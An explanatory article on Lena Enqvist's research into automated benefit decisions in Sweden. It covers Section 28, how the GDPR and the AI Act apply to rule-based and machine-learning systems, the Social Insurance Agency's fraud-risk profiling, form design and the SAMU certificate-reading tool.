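# Lena Enqvist on automated decision-making in Swedish public administration and social security

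## Enqvist's research and how Sweden automates benefit decisions

In automated decision-making, a public authority uses software for some or all of the steps in deciding a person's case, which include gathering the facts, applying the law to them and issuing the decision. Sweden has done this for about 50 years, especially in social security, where the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) decides on most benefits, including child allowance, parental benefit and sickness benefit. Lena Enqvist, a Swedish legal scholar, studies how this automation affects claimants' legal safeguards. She analyses statutes, court rulings and the agencies' own documents. She does not measure outcomes for claimants, so the dangers she describes are mostly arguments about how a system's design could affect a case.

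Enqvist is an associate professor of administrative law at Umeå University and holds the title of docent, a Swedish research qualification above the doctorate. Her university staff page, *Lena Enqvist*, also lists her as an editor of *Förvaltningsrättslig tidskrift*, the Swedish journal of administrative law. In her lecture slides, *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, she describes social security as a field where "high volume decisions have high individual stakes" and says she is generally interested in how digitalisation may shift discretion and responsibility.

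Between 2021 and 2025 Enqvist took part in "Human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decision-making systems" (HYDE), a project funded by the Swedish Research Council. In a semi-automated system, software does part of the work on a case and a person does the rest. According to Umeå University's project page, *HYDE*, the project covered law enforcement, social welfare and the moderation of online content. The researchers aimed to clarify what the human users of such systems are responsible for and how working with the software affects their judgement. They combined law with informatics, the study of how organisations use information systems. Enqvist's own work also combines these fields. For one article, she and Daniel Nylén, an informatics scholar at Umeå, interviewed a legal expert at the Social Insurance Agency.

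Enqvist wrote that article, *Striking the Balance* (2023), alone. It deals with how automation changes what claimants can tell the agency. She is also the sole author of *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* (2024), which compares two EU regulations; a 2023 article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act; and *Rule of Law in the Digital Age*, the chapter on Sweden in a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers. She wrote *Approaching the Human in the Loop* (2022) with Therese Enarsson and Markus Naarttijärvi, and several book chapters with Naarttijärvi. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a professor of administrative law and digitalisation in Copenhagen, led the Nordic project and has since published with Enqvist.

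### Why benefits attract automation

Automation is attractive partly because a national benefit system handles an enormous number of cases. Many benefits are paid monthly, so the same cases recur, and even a small saving per case adds up. The law also suits automation, as Enqvist explains in the 2023 article. Many benefit provisions consist of a limited set of conditions that an official can check one by one against the claimant's circumstances, much as a program would. Authorities also hope for quicker and more uniform decisions, since the same software applies the same test to everybody.

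Enqvist objects to the vocabulary used for automated systems. The people who build them talk about data collection, data processing and checks, as if the work were only a matter of managing information. Administrative law calls these steps investigation, examination and the evaluation of evidence. An authority that settles which facts count, and whether the claimant has proved them, has already exercised most of its power over that person before it issues a decision. So the principles of good administration, including the claimant's right to be heard, a fair procedure and the authority's duty of care, apply to the "checks" as much as to the final decision. Enqvist concedes that this point sounds trivial, but much of her later argument depends on it. It implies that the design of a drop-down menu is a legal matter if the menu is part of an investigation.

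She starts the 2024 article with cases in which this power went wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes and sent out around 433,000 faulty notices before the government scrapped it in 2020. The scheme led to a settlement of 1.2 billion Australian dollars. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, authorities using automated systems wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

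### From the child allowance to today's systems

Swedish authorities have used automated processes since at least the 1960s and introduced the first fully automated ones in the 1970s. The general child allowance followed in 1979. It suited the technology of the time because little about it is open to argument. The state pays a fixed amount to the custodians of every child under 16, and records show both the child's age and the custodian's identity.

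"Fully automated" here describes a procedure in which some cases may still need manual handling. According to Enqvist, as of 2023 the Social Insurance Agency did not decide every case automatically for any benefit, because it builds stops into all its decision systems. The automated process halts when information is missing or the system gives that information a low reliability score.

The shares she reports are from the early 2020s. Försäkringskassan has since published newer ones in its March 2026 report to the government, *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (roughly "operations and finances in balance").

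| Benefit | Enqvist, early 2020s | Agency, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dental care subsidy | about 99% automatic | about 99% automatic |
| Parental benefit | 65–71% automatic | about 74% automatic |
| Temporary parental benefit (mainly for care of a sick child) | no share given | about 70% automatic |
| Activity support and related payments (for people in labour-market programmes) | no share given | about 70% fully automatic, about 25% partly |
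| Child allowance | highly automated | large majority of payments automatic; software also decides about 30% of the cases that drop out for handling |
| Sickness benefit | partly automated | caseworkers decide first-time claims, with some automatic checks |
| Sickness compensation (for lastingly reduced work capacity) | no share given | manual |

The agency attributes the rise in automation for parental benefit to a software release in March 2025. The change for activity support was much larger, about 20 percentage points during 2024. Both figures should be compared with caution, since the agency acknowledges that it has no settled definition of "degree of automation". Some of its percentages count whole decisions, while others count single steps. All of them measure how often software decides, not how often its decisions are correct.

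Dental care is almost ideally suited to automation. Dentists report each treatment electronically through their own record systems, and the agency's software decides nearly all of the reports immediately. The cases left to caseworkers mostly concern whether the patient belongs to the Swedish insurance system. Sickness benefit is much harder to automate. A claimant must have a reduced capacity for work, and the agency judged that this condition requires a detailed individual assessment, which it could not automate. It therefore automated the handling of claims until it met technical or legal obstacles. In autumn 2025 it added automatic checks for people who apply to continue an existing sickness benefit, but a caseworker still decides first claims.

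The nature of the legal criteria explains only part of the pattern. Eligibility for housing allowance, which goes to families with children and to young people on low incomes, seems easy to check, yet caseworkers decide the applications, while software carries out about 90% of the final reconciliations. Försäkringskassan sees little room for extensive further automation because its IT systems are old and it has already automated the benefits with the largest volumes. The Social Insurance Inspectorate, which reviews the agency's work, came to a similar view in a 2026 report. The agency's reply, *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026), summarises the inspectorate's findings and raises no objection to them. Software could take over more steps, but the way the rules are written, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old systems limit how many, and politicians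 may expect more than the agencies can deliver.

People still do much of the work. In January 2026 the agency had 14,554 employees, about 1,100 more than a year earlier, and 9,605 of them were caseworkers or investigators. The agency also manually handles all requests from claimants to reconsider a decision.

### Section 28 and its municipal counterpart

In her chapter for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Enqvist describes how Swedish law left it unclear for decades whether an authority needed express statutory permission to automate decisions. The legislator had passed special rules allowing automated decisions in some sectors, including social security, tax and transport, but authorities in other sectors automated decisions without such rules. In 2014 a government inquiry, the E-delegation, concluded that Swedish law required no express authorisation and recommended repealing the special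 rules as unnecessary. Some stayed in force, including one in the Social Insurance Code, and calls for a clear general provision continued.

Under Section 28 of the Administrative Procedures Act of 2017, the general statute on how Swedish authorities handle cases, one officer may make a decision, several may make it jointly, or it may "be made automatically". The Act sets no further conditions. It does not limit automation to simple cases or particular benefits, or distinguish between kinds of software. The government wanted to remove the need for separate rules in each sector and to help digital administration grow. It considered the provision a statement of existing law, which is why Enqvist calls it declaratory.

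As a result, no formal rule prevents the Social Insurance Agency from automating decisions on any benefit, including sickness benefit. Other law still requires the system to apply the conditions for the benefit correctly, even where they are vague or complicated, and the procedure to give the claimant a hearing and a statement of reasons. Section 28 allows authorities to automate in general, but each system must be able to lawfully decide the type of case it is used for, and the authority that wants to automate is the first to assess whether it can.

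The provision on automated decisions does not fit perfectly with the rest of the Act. Section 31 requires a document showing who took each written decision, but no person takes a fully automated one. According to the government's bill, an authority may leave out details that do not apply. The Social Insurance Agency has an express exemption in its governing ordinance, while some other authorities omit the name without one. Official inquiries have criticised this inconsistency for creating needless uncertainty. There is a larger dispute over whether such a general provision on automated decisions satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

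Municipalities and regions, which run services such as schools and health care, can automate decisions in a large part of their work under a separate rule in Chapter 6, Sections 37–38 of the Local Government Act. Other statutes set the limits here too. According to the preparatory works for the municipal rule, for example, only a natural person can carry out the investigation that precedes an adoption or handle cases where social services must let a child express an opinion, since in the latter it is hard to see how anyone but a person could make sure that the child's views count.

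### Written rules and learned patterns

Nothing in Section 28 turns on how the software works, but for the claimant it matters a good deal. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written in advance. Someone reads the statute, translates it into code, and has to change the code when the law changes. A much simplified check for child allowance might look like this:

- If the child is under 16 and the applicant is registered as the child's custodian, then pay the fixed monthly amount.
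- If either piece of information is missing, then stop and pass the case to a caseworker.

Developers train a machine-learning system on a large set of data, often past cases, and it draws statistical inferences from the patterns in that data instead of following such a list. It might estimate, for instance, how likely an application is to contain an error. Lawyers are used to taking a condition in the statute and asking whether the facts fall under it. If–then rules imitate this reasoning, but Enqvist observes that statistical estimates follow a different logic.

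Suppose a register lists the child's birth year as ten years too early. An eight-year-old is then recorded as eighteen, the first condition fails, and the family gets nothing. The system will give the same answer every time until somebody corrects the record. A caseworker might have noticed that the child had just started school, but the rule has no step for considering such information. Its designers evaluated the evidence in the abstract, by deciding how much weight each piece of information would carry before this family applied.

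In the machine-learning system, the same mistake is one value among many and may hardly change the estimate. Enqvist is right to put this cautiously, because a wrong value can still change the result if the model gives it a lot of weight. The more typical weakness is in the training data. If officials used to investigate one group of claimants more often than others, they will have recorded more errors in that group, and a model trained on their records can carry the imbalance into new cases. Rule-based systems can also fail on a large scale, when their code mistranslates the law. Robodebt's averaging of incomes, which involved no machine learning, went wrong hundreds of thousands of times.

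Whether a system learns from data is separate from whether it decides alone. Enqvist's 2024 article compares a rule-based system that decides by itself, such as the one for Swedish parental benefit, to a machine-learning system that guides a caseworker. Those are the common combinations, but the other two are possible. Rule-based software can run preset checks on a claim and leave the decision to a caseworker, and a machine-learning system could in principle decide alone. In 2023 Enqvist knew of no Swedish authority that used machine learning for fully automated decisions involving the exercise of power over citizens or businesses, which matched what the National Audit Office had reported in 2020.

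The Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning for supplementary tasks, such as detecting possible fraud and, with a tool called SAMU, helping caseworkers find relevant passages in medical certificates. The boundary between machine learning and fixed rules can also blur within a single system. Developers may use statistical findings to choose which rules to write, or apply both a learned component and written rules to the same case.

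## What the GDPR and the AI Act require of rule-based and machine-learning systems

Two EU regulations, the GDPR and the AI Act of 2024, set most of the limits on how an authority may use rule-based and machine-learning systems. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data by any technology, while the AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data. In *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, Enqvist applies both regulations to a rule-based system that makes decisions by itself (type A) and a machine-learning system that assists a caseworker (type B). She finds that type A will probably fall outside the AI Act, while type B may face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

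The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Rule | Type A: rule-based, decides alone | Type B: machine learning, assists a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR (solely automated decisions) | Applies; needs an authorising law with safeguards | Usually does not apply, unless staff routinely approve the output |
| Articles 5, 6 and 9 GDPR (principles and legal basis) | Apply to the system in use | Apply to the system in use and to training on personal data |
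| Article 35 GDPR (impact assessment) | Usually applies | Usually applies |
| AI Act definition of an AI system | Probably not met | Met |
| AI Act high-risk duties | None | Likely for tools that assess eligibility, from 2 December 2027 |

### Article 22 and the system that decides alone

Article 22 GDPR applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic grant or refusal of parental benefit meets all three conditions.

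Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the automated decisions it covers or only gives people a right to object to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21). It held that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. Two of them, for contracts and for explicit consent, are of little use to a benefits authority, because it has no contract with the claimant and someone who depends on the money can hardly consent freely. The remaining exception, Article 22(2)(b), allows the decision if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

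Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Under Article 22(4), an authority can base a solely automated decision on such data only if the processing serves a substantial public interest, has a proportionate basis in law and comes with safeguards. If the agency ever automated decisions on sickness benefit, it would have to meet these conditions because the claims contain health data.

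An exception from Article 22 does not alone make the processing lawful. The authority also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which for benefits is normally the performance of a public task, and another under Article 9 for sensitive data. Both must rest on EU or national law. According to Enqvist, the legislature must pass a proportionate law, and the agency must then separately show that the particular processing is necessary for the task the law gives it. Efficiency alone is a weak argument, since the CJEU has held in another case that a lack of resources cannot justify interfering with fundamental rights. Rule-based systems have an advantage here because they normally use only the data their rules call for, so they rarely conflict with the principle of data minimisation, which limits processing to what the purpose requires.

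Before using a type A system, the agency must usually carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people concerned, under Article 35 of the GDPR. It can skip the assessment if an earlier one covered closely similar processing, or if the supervisory authority has listed the operation as exempt. It can also rely on an assessment the legislature made when it passed the law, but only if that law regulates the specific processing operation. A general permission to automate is not enough. Enqvist therefore expects most new type A systems to need an assessment, especially since each social security benefit carries its own risks.

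### The credit-score ruling and Section 28

In C-634/21, a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It said that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU found that calculating such a score is already a "decision" under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would make it hard for applicants to get an explanation, because the company would not owe them one and the bank would generally not have the information.

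The Court also said that, to qualify under Article 22(2)(b), a national law must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. The law must also oblige whoever controls the processing to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. It may not authorise profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, without meeting the requirements of Articles 5 and 6. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether the German provision on scoring met these requirements.

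Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedures Act contains no safeguards of its own. The Swedish legislature considers the Act as a whole sufficient, because its general safeguards protect people equally in automated and manual cases. Enqvist describes a continuing debate about this and cites a 2018 consultation response from the Swedish data protection authority as part of it. The doubts include whether such a general provision can lift the prohibition at all, and whether safeguards written without any particular technology in mind are adequate for every kind of automated decision.

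Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the CJEU in C-634/21, gave the first doubt some support. In his opinion, the subject matter of the national law has to match that of Article 22, and a law with very broad purposes cannot be the basis for an exception. The Court did not address this point, but Enqvist believes it confirmed the spirit of his reasoning, since a court can check a law against Articles 5 and 6 only if the law is precise enough to show what processing it permits and under which safeguards. She concludes that a general provision like Section 28 cannot justify an exception alone but may do so in combination with other legislation, which need not mention the GDPR and may be older than the automated system.

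Her conclusion is persuasive, but she infers it from the judgment. The Court set no standard for how detailed a law must be, and under recital 45 of the GDPR's preamble, countries do not need a separate law for each processing operation. The Social Insurance Agency is also better placed than many authorities, because the Social Insurance Code still contains its own rule on automated decisions and the legal conditions for each benefit give a fair idea of what data the software needs.

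Swedish law seems weaker on safeguards. Claimants have a right to be heard and can ask for a manual reconsideration, so the law comes close to providing the three minimum rights. The duties to minimise errors and prevent discrimination are harder to find in a procedural statute that treats manual and automated cases alike. Enqvist expects future CJEU rulings to clarify the limits.

Article 22 has not changed since she wrote, but the European Commission has proposed amending it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but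 still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

### When machine learning assists a caseworker

Article 22 normally does not apply to a type B system, because a person makes the decision, but that person's involvement has to be real. Enqvist cites 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which a decision may still count as solely automated if software produces a preliminary decision and an official routinely approves it. She thinks this is unlikely to apply to the tools she discusses, since caseworkers have to weigh the flagged information themselves.

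The credit-score ruling may bring more type B systems under Article 22 than she suggests. SCHUFA's customers also made the final decision, and the Court looked at how strongly they relied on the score. By analogy, a benefit tool's recommendation could itself count as the decision if it almost always determined the outcome. The analogy is imperfect, because the Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection that arose when one company calculated the score and another used it. A benefits agency that runs its own tool does both, so the claimant at least knows which body has to explain the result.

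Machine learning also requires a legal basis for training. If developers train a system on past benefit cases, they use data that claimants supplied for a different purpose. The GDPR restricts such reuse unless the new purpose is compatible with the old one or a law permits it. The Swedish government has treated testing as a normal part of carrying out an authority's statutory duties, and therefore as needing no explicit mandate. Enqvist asks whether a general duty to administer benefits could support training in the same way. She argues that, after C-634/21, the law would at least have to be precise enough to make clear which processing it authorises, for what reasons and with what safeguards.

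The GDPR can also make it harder to check a model for discrimination. Developers may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a model treats an ethnic group unfairly, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for this purpose. Developers may use the data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete them afterwards. When Enqvist wrote, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation amending the Act, extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. An agency can therefore use the exception to check a tool it has bought, but the new provision does not require it to do so.

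Synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing actual people, can reduce the problem. The Social Insurance Agency used both real and synthetic data to train SAMU, its tool for reading medical certificates. Synthetic data may still fall under the GDPR if someone could identify a person by combining them with other information. Once in use, a tool like SAMU needs only the data already in the case file, so the GDPR then applies to it much as it does to a type A system.

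### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Every machine-learning system meets this definition. Enqvist assumed that most type A systems would not, because EU legislators wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software, but she noted that this depends on how each system works.

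The final AI Act supports Enqvist's view. Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out operations according to rules that people alone have defined. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. A program that checks the conditions for child allowance is a clear example of an excluded system. But recital 12 counts some "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, when a system draws inferences from knowledge that people have encoded. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. A benefit system with a similar reasoning engine could therefore fall under the Act, even if its developers call it rule-based.

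Enqvist's finding holds for ordinary type A systems. The AI Act probably does not apply to the agency's software, even though that software decides most parental benefit cases without a caseworker. The Act would probably not cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's either. The GDPR therefore remains the main EU protection against most fully automated benefit decisions. Enqvist considers rule-based systems less risky in general, because people write their rules and can inspect them, but she warns that they may apply those rules too rigidly.

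### High-risk systems and the duties that follow

Point 5(a) in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, whether or not the system decides alone. Enqvist approves of this, because decision support can strongly influence the result even when a caseworker formally decides. She finds it unclear how closely a tool must be tied to the assessment of eligibility. She thinks an American tool called Insight, which flags possible quality problems in draft decisions, may be too remote. SAMU is closer, but she is not certain that it qualifies. If courts looked only at a tool's direct technical role, they could miss systems whose combined effect on decisions is large.

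Article 6(3) of the final Act, which her article does not discuss, makes this concern more pressing. A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. This exemption can cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for an assessment. A provider could argue that SAMU only does preparatory work, since it directs caseworkers to text that they then read. The provider first judges whether the exemption applies and must document that judgement. The material-influence condition should rule out tools that steer outcomes in practice, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

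Most duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the provider, who must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, keep records and design the system so people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign people to oversee the system. A public authority must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Enqvist worries that an authority could avoid most of these duties by buying a system instead of building one, although she finds that the Act partly prevents this. An authority is the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. It also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Enqvist expects authorities to become providers often, because benefit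 tools usually need a lot of adaptation. In her account, the original provider is then free of its duties, but under the Act as amended it must still supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

Enqvist worked from the February 2024 draft of the AI Act, and some of the numbering has since changed. The definition of a provider is now in Article 3(3) instead of 3(2), and the rules on becoming a provider are in Article 25 instead of 28. The fundamental rights assessment is in Article 27 instead of 29a, and the exception for sensitive data is in Article 4a instead of 10(5). Point 5(a) has the same number as before.

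The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including benefit systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

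Under Article 111 of the AI Act, if an authority starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act, but the GDPR applies throughout.

### Fraud-risk profiling of parental benefit claims

The Social Insurance Agency has selected claims for fraud checks with a machine-learning system that fits neither of Enqvist's types neatly. According to Computer Weekly, the agency introduced the system in 2013 and used it for temporary parental benefit. It gave each applicant a risk score, and a high enough score automatically led to an investigation. Enqvist mentions in a footnote that the credit-score ruling may matter for such profiling, but leaves the subject aside.

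In 2018 the Social Insurance Inspectorate concluded that the agency's model "in its current design does not pass for equal ...". The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains in *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* that it obtained the inspectorate's data after the agency had refused to release them. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the results, the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees, and was poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud. The data came from the 2018 inquiry, so they cannot show how the model performed in later years.

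Lighthouse Reports (2024) refers to a redacted note from 2020 in which the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was lawful. According to Amnesty International, the officer objected that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people.

Whether Article 22 applied depends on how the investigation affects the person. If a score automatically triggers an investigation, nobody exercises judgement at that step, even if a caseworker later decides on the benefit. But an investigation is less drastic than the near-certain refusal of a loan in C-634/21, and the CJEU did not consider whether such a check affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. If it does, the agency would have needed a law authorising the profiling. Under recital 71 of the GDPR, a law may expressly authorise profiling for fraud monitoring. Section 28 permits automatic decisions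 in general but does not mention risk scores.

Under the AI Act, such a system would probably be high-risk. The preamble links point 5(a) to checks on whether people are legitimately entitled to their benefits. Point 5(a) has no exception for detecting financial fraud, unlike the next point in the annex, on credit scoring. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply, because the system profiles people.

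The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, partly in response to the Lighthouse article. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked how the agency selected claims, what personal data it used and whether it had carried out an impact assessment. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning risk profile just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back for this benefit. In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing had ended, without ruling on whether it had been lawful.

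## How forms and decision support can narrow an individual assessment

An authority may be legally free to automate a benefit but lack facts that its software can use. In *Striking the Balance*, Enqvist coined the term "structural accuracy" for data whose format and wording are uniform enough for a machine to act on. Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on factual accuracy, which means that the data are true, complete and up to date. The GDPR, for example, obliges authorities to take reasonable steps to correct wrong personal data, but it sets no detailed format for collecting them.

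Suppose a form for temporary parental benefit asks for one employer and offers two answers about the parent's absence, "whole day" and "half day". A mother with two part-time jobs missed her morning shift at a bakery because her child was ill, then worked her usual evening shift at a hotel. A caseworker would understand this at once, but the form has no place for it. If she selects the bakery and "half day", the software can process her answer, but the case will have no record of the hotel job. Information can also fit a form and still be false, like the wrong birth year in the earlier child allowance example.

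People can usually recognise the same circumstance described in different words, but an automated check needs a limited set of expressions. Enqvist points out that several descriptions of an illness or a working life may be equally true. An authority that accepts only some of them makes its data easier to compare and process, which she regards as a benefit. But if it restricts them too much, the system may assess a simplified version of the claimant that no longer matches the circumstances relevant under the benefit rules.

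### How the agency's forms steer claimants

The Social Insurance Agency has good reasons to want structured answers. In 2019 a government-appointed delegation on incorrect welfare payments estimated that about three quarters of the money wrongly paid out, in manual and automated cases combined, resulted from incorrect or outdated information. Some claimants cheat, but others do not know which facts matter or that they have to report a change. A menu that follows the conditions for the benefit can help these claimants. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, recommends short preset choices over free text as one way to avoid inaccuracies.

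The same menu also limits what claimants can say about themselves. Swedish law does not expressly require free-text fields, but Enqvist reads the principles of good administration as requiring authorities to accommodate claimants' different needs. Authorities must also accept an application in any format unless a legal rule prescribes one. A legal expert at the agency told her and Nylén that without such a rule people could apply on "a piece of blotting paper". The agency uses its power to prescribe forms, but it cannot make them digital only, so it offers matching paper versions.

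According to the same expert, the digital forms have free-text fields, but claimants usually have to make a particular choice to open them. The agency wants people "to just click in" their answers, because free text often sends a case to manual handling. Another reason the expert gave is that an empty box can make claimants wonder what else the authority wants and whether they must write something.

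Both reasons are sensible, and hiding the field probably saves most claimants time. But it makes things harder for people with unusual circumstances, who must realise that none of the options fits and then find the field. Enqvist considers the design a form of nudging, or influencing a choice without removing any options.

Since 2022 the agency has also used warning messages, starting with temporary parental benefit. Before the claimant signs, software estimates the risk that the application contains inaccuracies. If the risk is high, a message recommends revising the details, but the claimant can still submit them unchanged. The agency expected the messages to reduce errors significantly. Enqvist sees the message as both service and control because it helps people apply correctly but also pushes them to describe their case in the system's terms. A true but uncommon answer could presumably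 trigger the warning too, and a cautious claimant might then change it.

Self-service also changes who has to catch mistakes. A caseworker who enters the information or reviews a scanned form can notice something odd and ask about it. Agency staff interviewed for the delegation's inquiry felt that this process shared responsibility for correct information more evenly, and that automation moved more of it to the claimant. Claimants sign "on honour and conscience", a declaration linked to criminal liability, so someone who picks the closest available option vouches for an answer that may not quite fit.

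### Two internal reviews from 2019

Enqvist's most concrete evidence comes from two of the agency's own quality reviews. One examined partly automated sickness benefit cases and found that, in 9% of them, the agency had missed information that people had supplied in free text or attached to applications or medical certificates. Some of it contradicted the certificate or suggested a different period of sickness from the one the agency had assumed. In other cases it indicated that the claimant needed rehabilitation, which the agency has a legal duty to coordinate, but nobody acted on it.

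The figure shows that a free-text field gives little protection if nobody considers what people write in it. It does not show that automation caused the omissions, because Enqvist gives no comparable figure for fully manual cases. It is also not an error rate for decisions, since some of the missed information may not have affected the outcome.

The other review concerned the automated handling of temporary parental benefit, for which the electronic form had no free-text field. The agency's reviewers objected that claimants could not explain complicated employment relationships that might affect their right to compensation. In 2023 Enqvist wrote that all the agency's forms included free-text options, so the agency had presumably added one to this form by then.

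Enqvist does not present these examples as proof of a general effect, and she expects little harm where the conditions are clear and easy to verify. A checkbox for a child's age, for example, leaves out nothing important. For other benefits, she concludes that it may be better not to automate a process if automation works only when claimants supply highly structured data. An authority that does automate needs routines to ensure that staff or software consider less structured evidence.

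Claimants can ask for corrections afterwards, under the GDPR's right to rectification or the Swedish rules on changing incorrect decisions. Enqvist thinks these rights help but are not enough, because the claimant has to discover the problem and act on it. It is also unclear how far the right to rectification covers information that nobody can objectively verify. She therefore places the main responsibility on the authority that designs the form.

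In a May 2025 report, Försäkringskassan (2025) listed a prototype that analyses free-text fields to sort cases into different workflows. Such a tool could reduce the work of handling free text, which would weaken the reason for hiding it. The tool would have to identify which comments matter, as SAMU is already meant to do with medical certificates.

### How SAMU reads a medical certificate

The agency can have claimants choose from a menu, but SAMU (short for "structured analysis of medical records") has to process whatever the doctor has written. Enqvist (2024), in *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar?* ("Black boxes and blind spots?"), examines how the tool could affect decisions on sickness compensation and activity compensation. Both benefits require that illness or another impairment has reduced the person's work capacity by at least a quarter. The reduction must be lasting for sickness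 compensation, while for activity compensation, which is for younger adults, it must be likely to continue for at least a year.

The medical certificate is the main, and often the only, evidence in these cases. Most caseworkers have no medical training, yet they must decide what the certificate proves. Psychiatric cases are especially difficult, because doctors have fewer objective findings to report and rely more on what patients tell them. In 2022, psychiatric conditions accounted for 90% of new grants of activity compensation and about half of new grants of sickness compensation.

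The agency organises the assessment around the diagnosis–function–activity (DFA) chain. A caseworker looks for a diagnosis, an impaired function that it causes, and an activity that the person can no longer do as a result. For example, depression might impair concentration, which might prevent someone from following written instructions. SAMU helps with the function and activity steps by linking the doctor's words to the ICF, the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability.

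SAMU consists of several machine-learning models, one for each ICF code it covers. Specialists, including advisers with expertise in psychiatry and rehabilitation medicine, first labelled many passages from medical certificates. From these examples, each model learned which words and phrases tend to accompany its code. SAMU processes each new certificate sentence by sentence and estimates how likely each passage is to describe one of the impairments or limitations covered by its codes.

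The caseworker sees the full certificate in one view and SAMU's analysis in another. The analysis lists the diagnoses, with links to medical guidance where it exists, and shows the marked passages under the headings "Functions" and "Activities". SAMU does not weigh the findings against each other or recommend a decision.

When Enqvist wrote, SAMU had 7 models for impaired functions and 14 for activity limitations. By the agency's count, the ICF contains about 20 mental impairments and about 80 activity limitations, so the tool covered roughly a third of the impairments and a sixth of the limitations. The agency had trained SAMU for cases with at least one psychiatric diagnosis and was considering extending it to physical impairments.

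Doctors describe impairments in so many ways that even a single code is hard to cover. A software architect at the agency said the training material contained about 9,200 different wordings for emotional functions and about 5,000 for hearing functions. The developers also had to choose how readily SAMU should mark a passage, since a more sensitive setting finds more impairments but also produces more false matches.

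The agency introduced SAMU to selected groups of caseworkers in 2021 and gradually gave it to more of them. According to an opinion article in the newspaper Flamman, it first used the tool for activity compensation and planned to add sickness compensation if an evaluation went well. By 2024 the tool covered both. Försäkringskassan's May 2025 report still listed SAMU as in production, but did not mention any new models or an extension to physical impairments. The agency's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) presents only a small selection of AI tools, which does not include SAMU, and refers to the 2025 report for others. The agency probably still uses SAMU, but the latest confirmation is from the 2025 report.

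### An invented certificate

The following certificate is a made-up example, and the middle column is a guess based on how SAMU works. The guess assumes that one of the models covers emotional functions and none covers physical impairments.

| Statement by the doctor | What SAMU might do | What the caseworker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurrent depression" | List the diagnosis and link to medical guidance | Find out how the depression affects this patient |
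| "Bursts into tears if she has to do two things at once" | Mark the passage under "Functions" | Decide what it proves about her capacity for work |
| "Always tired" | Mark it or miss it, depending on the models and their settings | Work out how much energy she has left |
| "Cannot sit for more than 20 minutes because of back pain" | Nothing | Find the passage and consider it together with the depression |
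| "Has good and bad days and cannot predict them" | Probably nothing, since it describes no single function | Consider whether she could hold a regular job |

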